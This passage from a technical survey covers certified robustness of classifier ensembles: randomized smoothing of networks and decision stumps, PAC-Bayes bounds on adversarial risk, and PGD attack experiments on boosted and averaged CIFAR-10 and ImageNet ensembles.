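| Ensemble | Training | One network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: 6 networks of different depths, learned weights | Noisy images | 24.7% | 31.0% |
| Liu and colleagues: 8 networks of one design, learned weights | Noisy images | 24.9% | 32.6% |
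| Horváth and colleagues: 10 networks of one design, equal weights | Noisy images | 22.0% | 29.8% |
| Horváth and colleagues: 10 networks of one design, equal weights | Noisy images, with a penalty for inconsistent answers | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| Horváth and colleagues: 10 networks of one design, equal weights | Adversarial training for smoothing | 37.2% | 38.8% |

Learned and equal weights give similar gains for networks trained only on noisy images. The gain is much smaller for networks already trained to be consistent under noise, because there is less variance to remove. Horváth and colleagues measured these gains on 500 test images, so the smallest is a gain of eight images, but they report that their results are statistically significant overall.

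Horváth and colleagues object that SWEEN's statistical analysis does not certify individual inputs. This objection applies to the theorem, which concerns averages over the data. But Liu and colleagues state that their experiments used the standard sampling procedure, with 100,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, which certifies individual images when applied to the whole ensemble.

### Training networks to differ

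Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, ask what makes an average robust. Suppose the gradient of each network's confidences changes by at most β per unit of distance, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble is then robust within radius r if, for every wrong label,

length of the average gradient of the lead ≤ (average lead)/r − βr.

If the ensemble is robust, the same inequality must hold with + βr in place of − βr. The average gradient is short when the networks' gradients partly cancel. If β is 0 and two networks each have a lead of 0.3 and a gradient of length 1, each is robust to a radius of 0.3. If their gradients are at right angles, the average gradient has length 0.71, so the ensemble is robust to a radius of 0.42. RobBoost used the same kind of cancellation between slopes.

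An ordinary network has a very large β, but smoothing guarantees that β is at most 2/σ², which is 8 at σ = 0.5. With β = 8, the sufficient condition cannot hold beyond a radius of about 0.35, because βr then exceeds the largest possible lead divided by r. The condition therefore serves as a guide for training, and the certificates come from the usual sampling.

Diversity-regularized training adds two penalties for each pair of networks that both classify a noisy image correctly. The first grows with the length of the sum of the two networks' gradients, so training favors short gradients that point in opposite directions. The second shrinks as the correct label's lead over each network's strongest rival label grows.

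The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three networks with equal weights.

| Base training | Radius | One network | Plain average | With diversity penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 0.5 | 47.4% | 53.6% | 57.9% |
| Noisy images | 1.5 | 13.6% | 15.9% | 24.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 54.4% | 57.8% | 60.2% |
| Adversarial | 1.5 | 21.9% | 24.2% | 30.3% |

These figures are matched by radius but probably not by noise level. Yang and colleagues plot the best result among three values of σ at each radius. Their table appears to do the same, since one row has high accuracy at radius 0 and still has positive accuracy at radius 2.0. If so, no single classifier would achieve the whole row. They report that separate curves for each σ lead to similar conclusions.

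Yang and colleagues and Horváth and colleagues differ more in how they describe the gains from plain averaging than in their results. Yang and colleagues call the gains marginal, usually under two percentage points, while Horváth and colleagues call them substantial. In both sets of results, averaging helps CIFAR-10 networks trained on noisy images by several points at moderate radii, and helps adversarially trained ones less. Most of the very small gains that Yang and colleagues found were on MNIST and ImageNet. They also tested SWEEN, whose learned weights did about as well as equal ones. Changing how the networks learn mattered more than reweighting them afterwards. At a radius of 1.0, networks trained on noisy images had a certified accuracy of 28.3% with learned weights and 29.2% with equal weights, compared with 34.2% after diversity training.

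Diversity training can reduce ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 from 21.6% to 24.2% for networks trained on noisy images, but lowered accuracy without perturbation from 58.2% to 52.2%.

*CEAR* trains networks with different noise levels, drawn at random from 0.5 to 1.5 times a base value, to make them differ. It combines their outputs either by weighting each network by its certified accuracy on validation images or by taking the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the networks' probability vectors. A minority of extreme outputs cannot shift this median far. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0.

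| Classifier | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| One smoothed network | 15% | 11% |
| SWEEN | 20% | 16% |
| CEAR without varied noise, weighted | 22% | 15% |
| CEAR without varied noise, geometric median | 25% | 16% |
| CEAR with varied noise, weighted | 23% | 20% |
| CEAR with varied noise, geometric median | 17% | 18% |

Varied noise helps at σ = 1.0, but at σ = 0.5 it makes little difference to the weighted version and hurts the geometric median. A user who wants robustness at this radius would do best with σ = 0.5 and no varied noise. The 51% reported earlier at a radius of 0.5 also came from a version without varied noise.

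The comparison with SWEEN depends on weak baselines. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.0, Liu and colleagues reported 31.0% for their ensemble of six and 25.0% for a single 110-layer network. That single network from 2020 matches the best CEAR ensemble, which is also made of 110-layer networks. Differences in training may explain the gap, but *CEAR* does not show an improvement over the best earlier smoothed ensembles.

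### Smoothing stumps without sampling

The exact ℓ∞ check for boosted stumps fails under an ℓ2 limit because the adversary can no longer move every feature independently. The Gaussian noise used in smoothing, however, is independent across features, and Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) use this independence to compute pA exactly in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*.

Take the three stumps from the earlier example:

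- f₁ = −1 + 2·[x₁ ≥ 0.3]
- f₂ = 0.5 − 1·[x₁ ≥ 0.6]
- f₃ = −0.8 + 1.6·[x₂ ≥ 0.2]

The input is (0.5, 0.5), the correct label is +1, and the noise has σ = 0.25. The value of f₃ is 0.8 when the noisy x₂ is at least 0.2 (probability 0.885) and −0.8 otherwise (probability 0.115). The table gives the final score in each case.

| Noisy x₁ | Probability | f₁ + f₂ | Score if f₃ = 0.8 | Score if f₃ = −0.8 |
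|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 0.212 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −1.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.444 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 or more | 0.345 | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.3 |

The score is negative in only two cases, which have a combined probability of 0.115 × (0.212 + 0.345), or 0.064. So pA is 0.936, and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.936), or 0.38.

This certificate applies to the smoothed vote, not the original one. Lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.3 and raising x₁ by 0.1 flips the original vote, a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.32.

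The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so the algorithm uses dynamic programming. It rounds every stump's outputs to a grid, typically of 100 steps, and keeps a list of the possible totals with their probabilities. It then adds one feature at a time, splitting the probability of each total among that feature's possible outputs. The list stays short because many combinations give the same total. The classifier itself uses the rounded outputs, so its certificate is exact.

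Exact computation removes the 0.1% chance of a false certificate and the 3.8σ limit on the radius. On the digits 1 and 5, it gave an average certified radius 33% larger than sampling with 100,000 copies did, and took less than a millisecond per image. Uniform noise between −λ and λ works the same way and certifies an ℓ1 radius of 2λ(pA − ½).

The method can also handle categorical features, such as a person's occupation. It calculates how much each category change could lower the correct label's score, and subtracts the largest of these effects before computing pA. Horváth and colleagues tested this on census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on the numerical features, certified accuracy averaged over the two classes was 68.1% with no category changes, 53.9% with one and 37.5% with two.

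### Boosting on certified correctness

The simplest training method fits one stump to each feature independently. Each example counts on both sides of a threshold, weighted by the probability that its noisy value falls on that side. On breast cancer data with σ = 1, stumps trained this way had a certified accuracy of 86.1% at a radius of 0.5. Stumps trained on randomly drawn noisy copies had 75.2%, and stumps trained on clean data had 25.5%.

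These stumps are trained to be correct on a typical noisy copy, but a certificate at radius r requires the correct label on at least a fraction Φ(r/σ) of the copies. Horváth and colleagues propose two boosting schemes that train for this stricter requirement.

RobTreeBoost adds one stump at a time, and for each example it finds the score that decides certification. In the example above, a radius of 0.4 would need the correct label on 94.5% of the copies, so the deciding score is at the 5.5th percentile. That score is −0.3, although the clean score is 2.3. RobTreeBoost then fits the next stump to close the gap between the deciding score and the correct label.

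RobAdaBoost is a version of AdaBoost with 20 voters. Each voter is an ensemble of smoothed stumps, because a single stump is rarely consistent enough under noise to be certified. A voter counts as wrong on an example unless it is certifiably correct there at radius r. The algorithm computes each voter's weight from this certified error and raises the weight of the examples on which the voter counts as wrong. The counting rule for votes then determines whether the final vote has a certificate at r. AdaBoost's usual bound therefore applies to certified errors on the training set, provided each voter is certifiably correct on more than half of the example weight.

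The table shows certified accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations, alongside Wang and colleagues' 2020 results for stump ensembles without smoothing. The boosted results come from RobTreeBoost for the two medical datasets and from RobAdaBoost for the images.

| Dataset | Radius | Wang and colleagues | Independent stumps | Boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.7 | 60.6% | 75.2% | 82.5% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | – | 68.2% | 71.4% |
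| Sandals against sneakers | 0.4 | 51.5% | 81.2% | 84.5% |
| MNIST, 1 against 5 | 0.8 | 63.4% | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.8 | 23.0% | 89.6% | 89.6% |

Smoothing accounts for most of the improvement, and boosting adds between zero and seven percentage points. On the three image tasks, the independent and boosted versions use the same noise, σ = 0.25, so the comparison isolates the effect of boosting. On the medical data, the noise levels differ. For breast cancer, σ is 4 for the independent stumps and 0.25 for the boosted ones, and the gain is ten of the 137 test patients. Boosting also raised training time on the image tasks from about 15 seconds to about ten minutes.

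The results under ℓ1 perturbations are similar. On the digits 1 and 5 at a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy was 83.8% for the method of Wang and colleagues, 94.1% for independent stumps and 98.1% with boosting.

The exact calculation does not extend to arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees. Such trees can share features, so their outputs under noise are no longer independent.

### Norms, radii and running costs

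The main certificates here cover ℓ2 balls, or ℓ1 balls with uniform noise. An ℓ2 certificate can be converted into an ℓ∞ one, but the ℓ2 radius needed grows with the square root of the number of input values. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74. At a radius of 1.75 and σ = 0.5, the best ensemble of Horváth and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 25.0%. The boosted trees of Andriushchenko and Hein reached about the same figure with a direct ℓ∞ certificate. An ImageNet photograph of the usual size has 150,528 colour values, so the same conversion needs an ℓ2 radius of 12.2, but the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 samples and σ = 1 is 3.8.

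Even the ℓ2 radii are small in everyday terms. Within a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, an adversary can change every colour value by less than 5 on the 0–255 scale, or a single value from 0 to 255.

Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy. On images with no adversarial perturbation, the SWEEN ensemble of six had an accuracy of 84.2% at σ = 0.25, 71.7% at 0.5 and 53.2% at 1.0. The same σ applies to all inputs, so a user who wants certificates at large radii also gets more wrong answers on images that nobody attacks.

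Each prediction after certification still requires many noisy copies of the input. Liu and colleagues cite 100 as the usual number, so an ensemble of ten networks needs 1,000 evaluations per prediction unless it stops early. The prediction is only an estimate of G's output, and it can differ from the certified label when the vote is close.

Pixel noise also does little against rotations and shifts, which can change an image by far more than these radii. Horváth and colleagues cite other versions of smoothing that certify robustness to such transformations.

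## Bounds on how often a vote will fail on unseen data

A certificate covers one input, so certified accuracy describes only the inputs checked. Robust error can be much higher on new data than on the training data. In one set of experiments with VGG image classifiers on CIFAR-10, *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) found a gap between training and test of 9 percentage points for ordinary error and 51 points for robust error. VC-based bounds on robust risk cover every allowed perturbation, but they are uninformative for neural networks of practical size. PAC-Bayes bounds, which suit weighted votes, are much lower, though they often apply to a kind of perturbation that is easier to withstand.

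### Prior weights, learned weights and the factor of two

PAC-Bayes starts with a prior P, a set of weights on the voters that the learner fixes before seeing the sample. After seeing it, the learner chooses the posterior Q, the weights that the vote will use. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the weights have moved:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln( Q(h) / P(h) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the voters' learned weights, Q, from their prior weights is 0 if the weights have not changed. With 100 voters and equal prior weights, it is 2.3 if Q spreads the weight evenly over ten voters and 4.6 if Q puts it all on one. A larger divergence means the bound includes a larger allowance for overfitting.

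The method bounds the risk of the average voter, weighted by Q. The vote's risk is at most twice this.

Doubling can be very wasteful. In the earlier table of three voters, suppose that the perturbations a, b and c are equally likely. Each voter is wrong a third of the time, so the bound is 67%, but the vote is never wrong. An alternative called the C-bound also uses the variation in the vote's margin. If the average margin is positive,

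risk of the vote ≤ 1 − (average margin)² / (average squared margin).

The margin in the table is always 1/3, so this bound is 0. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) trains votes by minimising a PAC-Bayes version of the C-bound. *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound* (2021) instead puts a probability distribution over whole sets of weights. Viallard and colleagues, who extended PAC-Bayes to adversarial perturbations, use the doubled bound and suggest both alternatives for future work.

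### Random perturbations in place of the worst one

Their setting has two labels, −1 and +1. Each voter outputs a number between −1 and +1, and the vote is the sign of the weighted average. Each example has its own probability distribution over perturbations, which leads to two risks:

- The averaged risk is the chance that the vote is wrong on a random example after one random perturbation.
- The averaged-max risk is the chance that the vote is wrong on at least one of n random perturbations of the example.

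The averaged risk is never larger than the averaged-max risk, which grows with n but never exceeds the true robust risk. Suppose 2% of the random perturbations of an image cause the vote to misclassify it. That image adds 0.02 to the averaged risk and, with n = 100, 0.87 to the averaged-max risk, but it adds 1 to the robust risk because an adversary needs only one harmful perturbation.

For the averaged risk, let r̂ be the average voter's error on m training examples with n perturbations each, and let r be its error on new data. A voter with output h(x) has error (1 − y·h(x))/2, which is 0 for a fully confident right answer and 1 for a fully confident wrong one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every choice of Q satisfies

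r ≤ r̂ + √( [ KL(Q‖P) + ln((m + 1)/δ) ] / (2m) ),

and the averaged risk of the vote is at most 2r. Because the bound holds for every Q at once, the learner can choose the weights that minimise it.

If m is 5,000, δ is 0.05, r̂ is 2% and the weights still equal the prior, the formula limits the vote's averaged risk to 10.8%. Viallard and colleagues also prove a tighter version without the square root, which gives a limit of 6.2% in this case.

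The number of perturbations per example, n, does not appear in the allowance, because perturbed copies of the same image are not independent evidence about new images. The proof sorts the m × n perturbed examples into n groups, each with one copy of every original example. The members of a group are independent, but the groups may depend on one another in any way, so having more than one group does not change the allowance. For example, the allowance is the same for 5,000 images with 100 perturbations each as for 5,000 images with one perturbation each.

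### What the total-variation term measures

The bound on the averaged-max risk needs a different proof, because each voter may have a different worst perturbation. It starts from the average of the voters' separate worst cases. If Eᵢ is the set of n perturbations sampled for example i, the average voter's worst-case error on new data is at most

(1/m) Σᵢ Σₕ Q(h) · max over ε in Eᵢ of (1 − yᵢ·h(xᵢ + ε))/2 + √( [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ] / (2m) ).

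Doubling this again gives a bound for the vote. Computing the first term requires the error of every voter on every perturbation. Viallard and colleagues therefore derive a second version, meant to be easier to optimise, which replaces that term with

(the vote's worst average error over Eᵢ, averaged over i) + (the total-variation term).

The total-variation term measures how much the voters disagree about which sampled perturbation is worst. For each example, one picks a single probability distribution over the n perturbations for all voters. A voter's contribution is 1 minus the probability that this distribution gives to the voter's worst perturbation. The term is smallest when the distribution puts all its probability on the perturbation that is worst for the largest share of the voter weight. If voters with 70% of the weight have the same worst perturbation, the term is then 0.3 for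 that example.

The total-variation term penalises a vote whose voters err on different perturbations, which is the property that makes it robust. In the table of three voters, the vote's worst average error is 1/3 and the total-variation term is 2/3, so they sum to 1. If all three voters err on perturbation a instead, the worst average error is 1 and the total-variation term is 0, which also sum to 1. The bound is therefore the same for a robust vote as for one that an adversary can always fool.

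### Six tasks with voting trees

Viallard and colleagues tested both bounds on votes of differentiable decision trees. Each split in such a tree sends an input partly left and partly right, in proportions that depend on a random half of the pixels, and the tree outputs a weighted average of its leaf values. Small changes to the input therefore change the output smoothly, which gradient attacks such as PGD require.

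The experiments used six two-class tasks, three with handwritten digits and three with pictures of clothes. For each task, adversarial training on about 7,000 images produced the trees and the prior. Minimising one of the bounds on a separate set of 5,000 images gave the posterior, and about 2,000 images were left for testing. The training procedure also used the 5,000 images to choose among 20 candidate priors, which adds ln 20, or about 3, to the bracket in each bound.

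Viallard and colleagues sampled perturbations by attacking the prior vote, then adding 100 different random noises of at most 0.01 per pixel to the result. The table shows votes trained and attacked with PGD, at an ℓ2 radius of 1, with each tree's output rounded to −1 or +1. The bounds hold with 95% confidence. The last column gives the test error under PGD without the added noise.

| Task | Averaged risk: measured / bound | Averaged-max risk: measured / bound | Error under standard PGD |
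|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 2.1% / 6.5% | 2.5% / 14.3% | 2.8% |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 11.1% / 36.0% | 12.9% / 44.2% | 14.8% |
| Digits 5 and 6 | 4.5% / 15.7% | 5.5% / 22.7% | 5.7% |
| Sandals and ankle boots | 8.6% / 22.7% | 9.6% / 29.9% | 10.3% |
| Tops and pullovers | 7.7% / 20.3% | 8.1% / 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Coats and shirts | 30.6% / 76.8% | 31.9% / 84.7% | 38.9% |

(Each bound produced its own vote. The last column is for the vote trained on the averaged bound, and the figure for the other vote differs by at most 0.4 percentage points.)

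The bounds are typically two and a half to six times the measured risks, which is close for a statistical bound on a learned classifier. The bounds for coats and shirts are below 100% but of little use, because a classifier that always gave the same answer would have a robust error of about 50%. The averaged-max bound is looser partly because it keeps the square root. Even with no training errors and no change in the weights, it could not fall below 6.6% on 5,000 images.

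Rounding the trees' outputs greatly lowered the averaged-max bound. On the digits 1 and 7, trees with unrounded outputs had almost the same measured risk (2.8%), but a bound of 138.9%, which guarantees nothing. The total-variation term was responsible, since the version without it gave 13.6% for the same vote. When outputs are real numbers, tiny differences decide which of the 100 perturbations is worst for each tree, so the worst perturbation varies between trees even where none of the perturbations would change an answer. Rounding removes most of these differences.

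Training with an attack improved both the risks and the bounds. Without it, the averaged risk on the digits 1 and 7 was 26.3% and the bound was 57.7%. But minimising a bound did not make the votes more robust than ordinary adversarial training did. Trees trained only in the first stage, with standard PGD, had an error of 2.7% under PGD on the digits 1 and 7, compared with 2.8% for the full method. The second stage adds a guarantee with little or no loss of robustness.

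### The distance to the worst case

The guarantee covers only perturbations drawn from the chosen distribution. That distribution must be fixed before the learner uses the 5,000 images, so the attack used to construct it can target the prior vote but not the final one. A real adversary would attack the final vote and would not add random noise to the best perturbation it found.

Viallard and colleagues relate the two cases by an inequality:

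robust risk ≤ averaged risk + TV(Π, Δ).

Here Δ is the distribution of randomly perturbed examples, Π is the distribution of examples under their worst perturbations, and TV is the total-variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. Computing this distance would require the worst perturbation of every example, and the experiments do not estimate it. For digital images with continuous random noise, the distance is 1, because there are finitely many images, each with one designated worst perturbation, and continuous noise has zero probability of producing exactly any of the resulting points. The inequality then guarantees only that the robust risk is at most the averaged risk plus 100%.

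They nevertheless conclude that their bounds give informative guarantees on the usual robust risk, because the error under the standard attack was lower than the bounds. The error was lower in every row of the table above, but those rows cover only one attack, and the pattern fails elsewhere in their results. For the digits 4 and 9, a vote trained without a defence had an averaged risk of 15.7% under IFGSM, an attack like PGD without the random start. The bound on this risk was 38.7%, but the standard version of the attack caused an error of 44.7%. The theorem still holds, because it limits only the averaged risk.

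An exact check on held-out data avoids the problem. Andriushchenko and Hein's robust stumps for the digits 2 and 6 had an exact robust error of 9.2% on 1,990 test images. If those images are a random sample, the true robust risk is at most 11.9% with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error. A PAC-Bayes bound could also cover the whole perturbation set if the exact worst-case error of every voter were known. This is feasible for ordinary decision trees, since checking one tree takes linear time. But the bound would still average the voters' separate worst cases, so it would not reflect the benefit of voters that fail at different perturbations.

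*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) combines PAC-Bayes with randomized smoothing to get informative bounds on the adversarial risk of stochastic neural networks, whose weights are random instead of fixed. A majority vote over the same random weights has at most twice the average adversarial risk of the individual networks, so a bound below 50% on that average would also be informative for the vote.

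### A bound that includes a certified radius

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* handles the worst case differently, using voters that are copies of one trained network with Gaussian noise added to the weights. Each voter's input also has Gaussian noise, and the vote outputs the most frequent label over both kinds of noise. The theorem assumes two labels, inputs of length at most B, and a network of n layers with h units each and ReLU activations (which turn negative values into zero). It also assumes that the noise has the same standard deviation σ for the weights and the inputs.

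With pA and pB now taken over both kinds of noise, the vote keeps its label within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ × √( −2 ln( 1 − (√pA − √pB)² ) ).

With high probability, the share of new examples that have a harmful perturbation within their own radius R is at most

(training error at margin γ) + (an allowance that grows with KL(Q‖P) and shrinks with the sample size).

Unlike the 2021 bounds, this result covers every perturbation within radius R. But R varies between inputs and is very small where the vote is close, so the result does not bound the robust risk at a fixed radius.

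The formula for R is also more conservative than necessary. At σ = 0.5, pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05, it gives 0.64, while the usual smoothing formula gives 0.82. The usual formula applies to this vote too, because the noise on the weights is independent of the input.

A bigger difficulty is the size of σ. The proof requires that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes no output by more than γ/8 on any input of length up to B. When the noise is small compared with the input, this limits σ to about

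σ ≈ γ / ( 256 · n · B · √(h ln(8nh)) · S^((n−1)/n) ),

where S is the product of the layers' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If the norms are smaller, noise in one layer grows less on its way to the output, so the proof can allow a larger σ. A larger σ increases the radius and also reduces the divergence, which is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ².

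The paper gives no numerical value for the bound, but its formulas allow a rough estimate. Its MNIST network has four layers of weights, with 32 units in each of the three hidden layers and 10 outputs. Suppose B is 10, every spectral norm is 1 and γ is 10, which is generous because no label could lead another by more than about 14. Then σ is about 0.00007, and an input with pA = 0.95 has a certified radius below 0.0001. With 60,000 training images, the allowance is more than 350, and any value above 1 is uninformative. For a network like this, the theorem gives a reason to reduce spectral norms, but it does not predict an error rate.

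Two recent papers give other bounds in the same family. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error on the worst class, which can be high even when the average error is low. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives a bound for single networks that classify graphs, with each graph replaced by its worst allowed perturbation.

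### Penalising correlated weights

Computing every layer's spectral norm throughout training would take a lot of computation, so the 2025 work uses a penalty on the angles between a matrix's rows, which takes less. The spectral norm depends on these angles and on the lengths of the rows. For example, two rows of length 1 give a norm of 1.41 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The penalty can leave out the lengths because weight decay, a standard part of training, already limits them.

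The method finds the angles with little computation by removing the ReLU steps, which leaves the network equivalent to a single matrix with one row per label. It passes Gaussian noise through this linear network and measures the correlation between each pair of outputs, which equals the cosine of the angle between the two rows. The penalty is the sum of the absolute correlations times a constant α, and the method recomputes it once per pass through the training data. This added 0.5% to the training time on MNIST, 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on ImageNet.

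The penalty acts on the combined matrix, but the theorem involves the norms of the separate layers. Still, in small networks for MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, the product of the layers' norms fell clearly as α rose from 0 to 0.5. Large values of α reduced training accuracy, so the main experiments used 0.1 and 0.2.

In those experiments, certified accuracy improved on all four datasets, and *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* describes the gain in radius as modest. The certificates came from sampling, as in ordinary smoothing. Each of the 10,000 or 100,000 samples used fresh noise on both the weights and the image. The certificates are valid for any σ and do not depend on the bound for unseen data.

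The experiments chose σ by a search rather than from the theorem. The search found the largest noise variance between 0.01 and 1 at which noise on the weights lowered training accuracy by no more than 2% on MNIST or 5% on the other datasets. Even the smallest variance in this range gives σ = 0.1, over a thousand times the estimate above. A network with smaller spectral norms can also tolerate more noise in this search, and the radius grows in proportion to σ. Part of the gain may therefore come from the larger σ, and the published curves do not separate this effect from any increase in agreement among the voters.

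## Attack experiments on ensembles of neural networks

Most ensembles of neural networks have no certificate, so the evidence for their robustness comes from attacking them, and a better attack can overturn it. For one ensemble described below, accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11%.

### Five small networks against one large one

Abernethy and colleagues tested their boosting method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained five small networks, the voters, in stages and compared the ensemble with one deeper network that had ordinary PGD adversarial training. The deeper network had 110 layers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. The smaller voters had 12 layers for MNIST and 20 for the other two datasets, while the larger voters had 18 for MNIST and 32 for the others. The table shows accuracy under PGD with 20 steps and ten random restarts.

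| Dataset | ε | One deep network | Five smaller voters | Five larger voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 91.4% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 63.4% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 46.0% | 45.6% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 28.9% | 27.4% | 29.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 35.4% | 31.2% | 38.1% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 11.0% | 12.2% | 14.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble of five 32-layer networks slightly outperformed the single 110-layer network at every radius, but the ensemble of five 20-layer networks often did slightly worse. Size may explain much of this. Five 32-layer networks have slightly more parameters than one 110-layer network. By the parameter count that Horváth and colleagues give, five 20-layer networks have only about 78% as many. The ImageNet ensembles are much larger than the network they beat.

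The advantage in training time is clearer. On CIFAR-10, the first voter trains for 10 passes through the data and each later voter for twice as many as the one before, for a total of 310 passes. Each pass takes little computation because the voters are small. Abernethy and colleagues report that the ensembles trained in a fraction of the deep network's time and had higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for any given training time. They did not compare the ensembles with existing faster methods of adversarial training for single networks, though boosting could use those methods too. The ensembles save time only in training, since every prediction needs all five networks.

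They also boosted smoothed networks and compared their certified ℓ2 accuracy with published results for a single smoothed network. With 32-layer voters and a radius of 1.0, the ensemble's certified accuracy was 39.1% on CIFAR-10 and 45.4% on ImageNet, compared with 38% and 45% for the single network. The ensemble gained at most about two percentage points at any radius, and it was slightly worse at three of the nine CIFAR-10 radii.

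The attack results are harder to interpret because training used the shortcut described above, which reuses the earlier networks' scores on the clean image. Suppose there are two labels, and a perturbation lowers the earlier networks' lead for the correct label from 2 to −2. If the new network has a lead of 1 at that perturbation, training computes a combined lead of 3, although the true one is −1. Training then does little to correct the error because the ensemble appears to classify the perturbed image correctly.

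Zhang and colleagues, who developed MRBoost, later reran it without the shortcut. With 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 51.0% for one network, 50.1% for two and 53.3% for five. They did not run the version with the shortcut on the same networks, so these experiments do not show how much the shortcut reduces robustness.

### What a 20-step attack can miss

In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) attacked several CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20 and then 500 steps of PGD, using perturbations of up to 8/255. Twenty steps were enough for some networks and far too few for others. Their ensembles average the networks' probabilities. The last column of the table gives accuracy on a fixed set of perturbed images that fool two other networks.

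| Classifier | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Images made to fool other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 95% | 9% | 4% | 26% |
| Two ordinary networks | 95% | 38% | 2% | 22% |
| One adversarially trained network | 84% | 45% | 44% | 81% |
| One wider adversarially trained network | 85% | 47% | 47% | 84% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained as one | 87% | 52% | 52% | 85% |

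The pair of ordinary networks seems far more robust than a single one after 20 attack steps, but both have almost no robustness after 500. Averaging the two networks made harmful perturbations slower to find but did not eliminate them.

The adversarially trained classifiers lost at most one point of accuracy when the attack was lengthened from 20 to 500 steps. The boosted ensembles also learn from perturbed images, so a collapse like the ordinary pair's seems unlikely. But the 1.4-point lead on CIFAR-10 is small compared with the effect of changing the attack. Zhang and colleagues measured 54.1% accuracy for one adversarially trained network under 20 steps of PGD, 53.8% under 100 steps and 50.1% under AutoAttack. Neither they nor Abernethy and colleagues report AutoAttack results for their boosted ensembles.

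### Ensembles against single networks of equal size

A fair comparison gives the single network as many parameters as the whole ensemble. The wider network in the table has about as many parameters as the pair trained as one, but its accuracy after 500 steps was 47%, compared with 52% for the pair. Grefenstette and colleagues also averaged two networks that had been trained separately, each against its own perturbations, and this pair reached only 47%. They conclude that the gain comes from attacking and training the ensemble as a single model.

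Training the average does not require each network to be accurate by itself. In an ensemble of four, the members classified between 49% and 79% of clean images correctly, and the ensemble classified 88% correctly. Under the strongest attack, the best member's accuracy was 43.9% and the ensemble's was 49.7%, so the ensemble was more robust than any of its members, as in the earlier example of three voters. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each network may be more confident on the images where it is robust, which would give it more influence there, but they did not test this. Going from two networks to four added almost no robustness.

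Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for MRBoost, using five 18-layer networks with a total of 55.9 million parameters. One baseline was the same five networks adversarially trained together as one model, and the other was a single 152-layer network with 58.2 million parameters. They tested all three on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD with a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Classifier | No attack | PGD, 20 steps |
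|---|---|---|
| Five networks trained together | 82.6% | 51.7% |
| One 152-layer network | 82.7% | 52.3% |
| Five networks, boosting method of Abernethy and colleagues | 82.8% | 53.3% |
| MRBoost, first network only | 81.3% | 51.9% |
| MRBoost, five networks | 86.2% | 54.4% |

MRBoost beat the single network of similar size by about two percentage points in robust accuracy and 3.5 in ordinary accuracy. Both boosting methods did slightly better when each new network started from the previous one's weights, as in the table. Each boosted network trained for 100 passes through the data. The baselines may have had less training in total, but Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer training did not help such models.

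The two sets of experiments gave different results for training an ensemble as one model. In 2018, an ensemble trained this way beat a single network of equal size by five points, but in 2022 one did slightly worse than a single network of equal size. The earlier ensemble had two wide networks and trained on clean and perturbed images together, while the later one had five narrower networks. Any of these differences could have affected the results. Boosting might also be easier to optimise, since it trains one network at a time, but Zhang and colleagues say they do not know why it does better.

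### What the margin loss adds to one network

Part of MRBoost's gain comes from its loss function, which also works without an ensemble. The usual cross-entropy loss is

CE(s, j) = −ln( e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_i) ),

where s is the list of scores and j is the desired label. For a correct label y and a wrong label y′, the margin loss adds a second term with all the scores negated:

CE(s, y) + CE(−s, y′).

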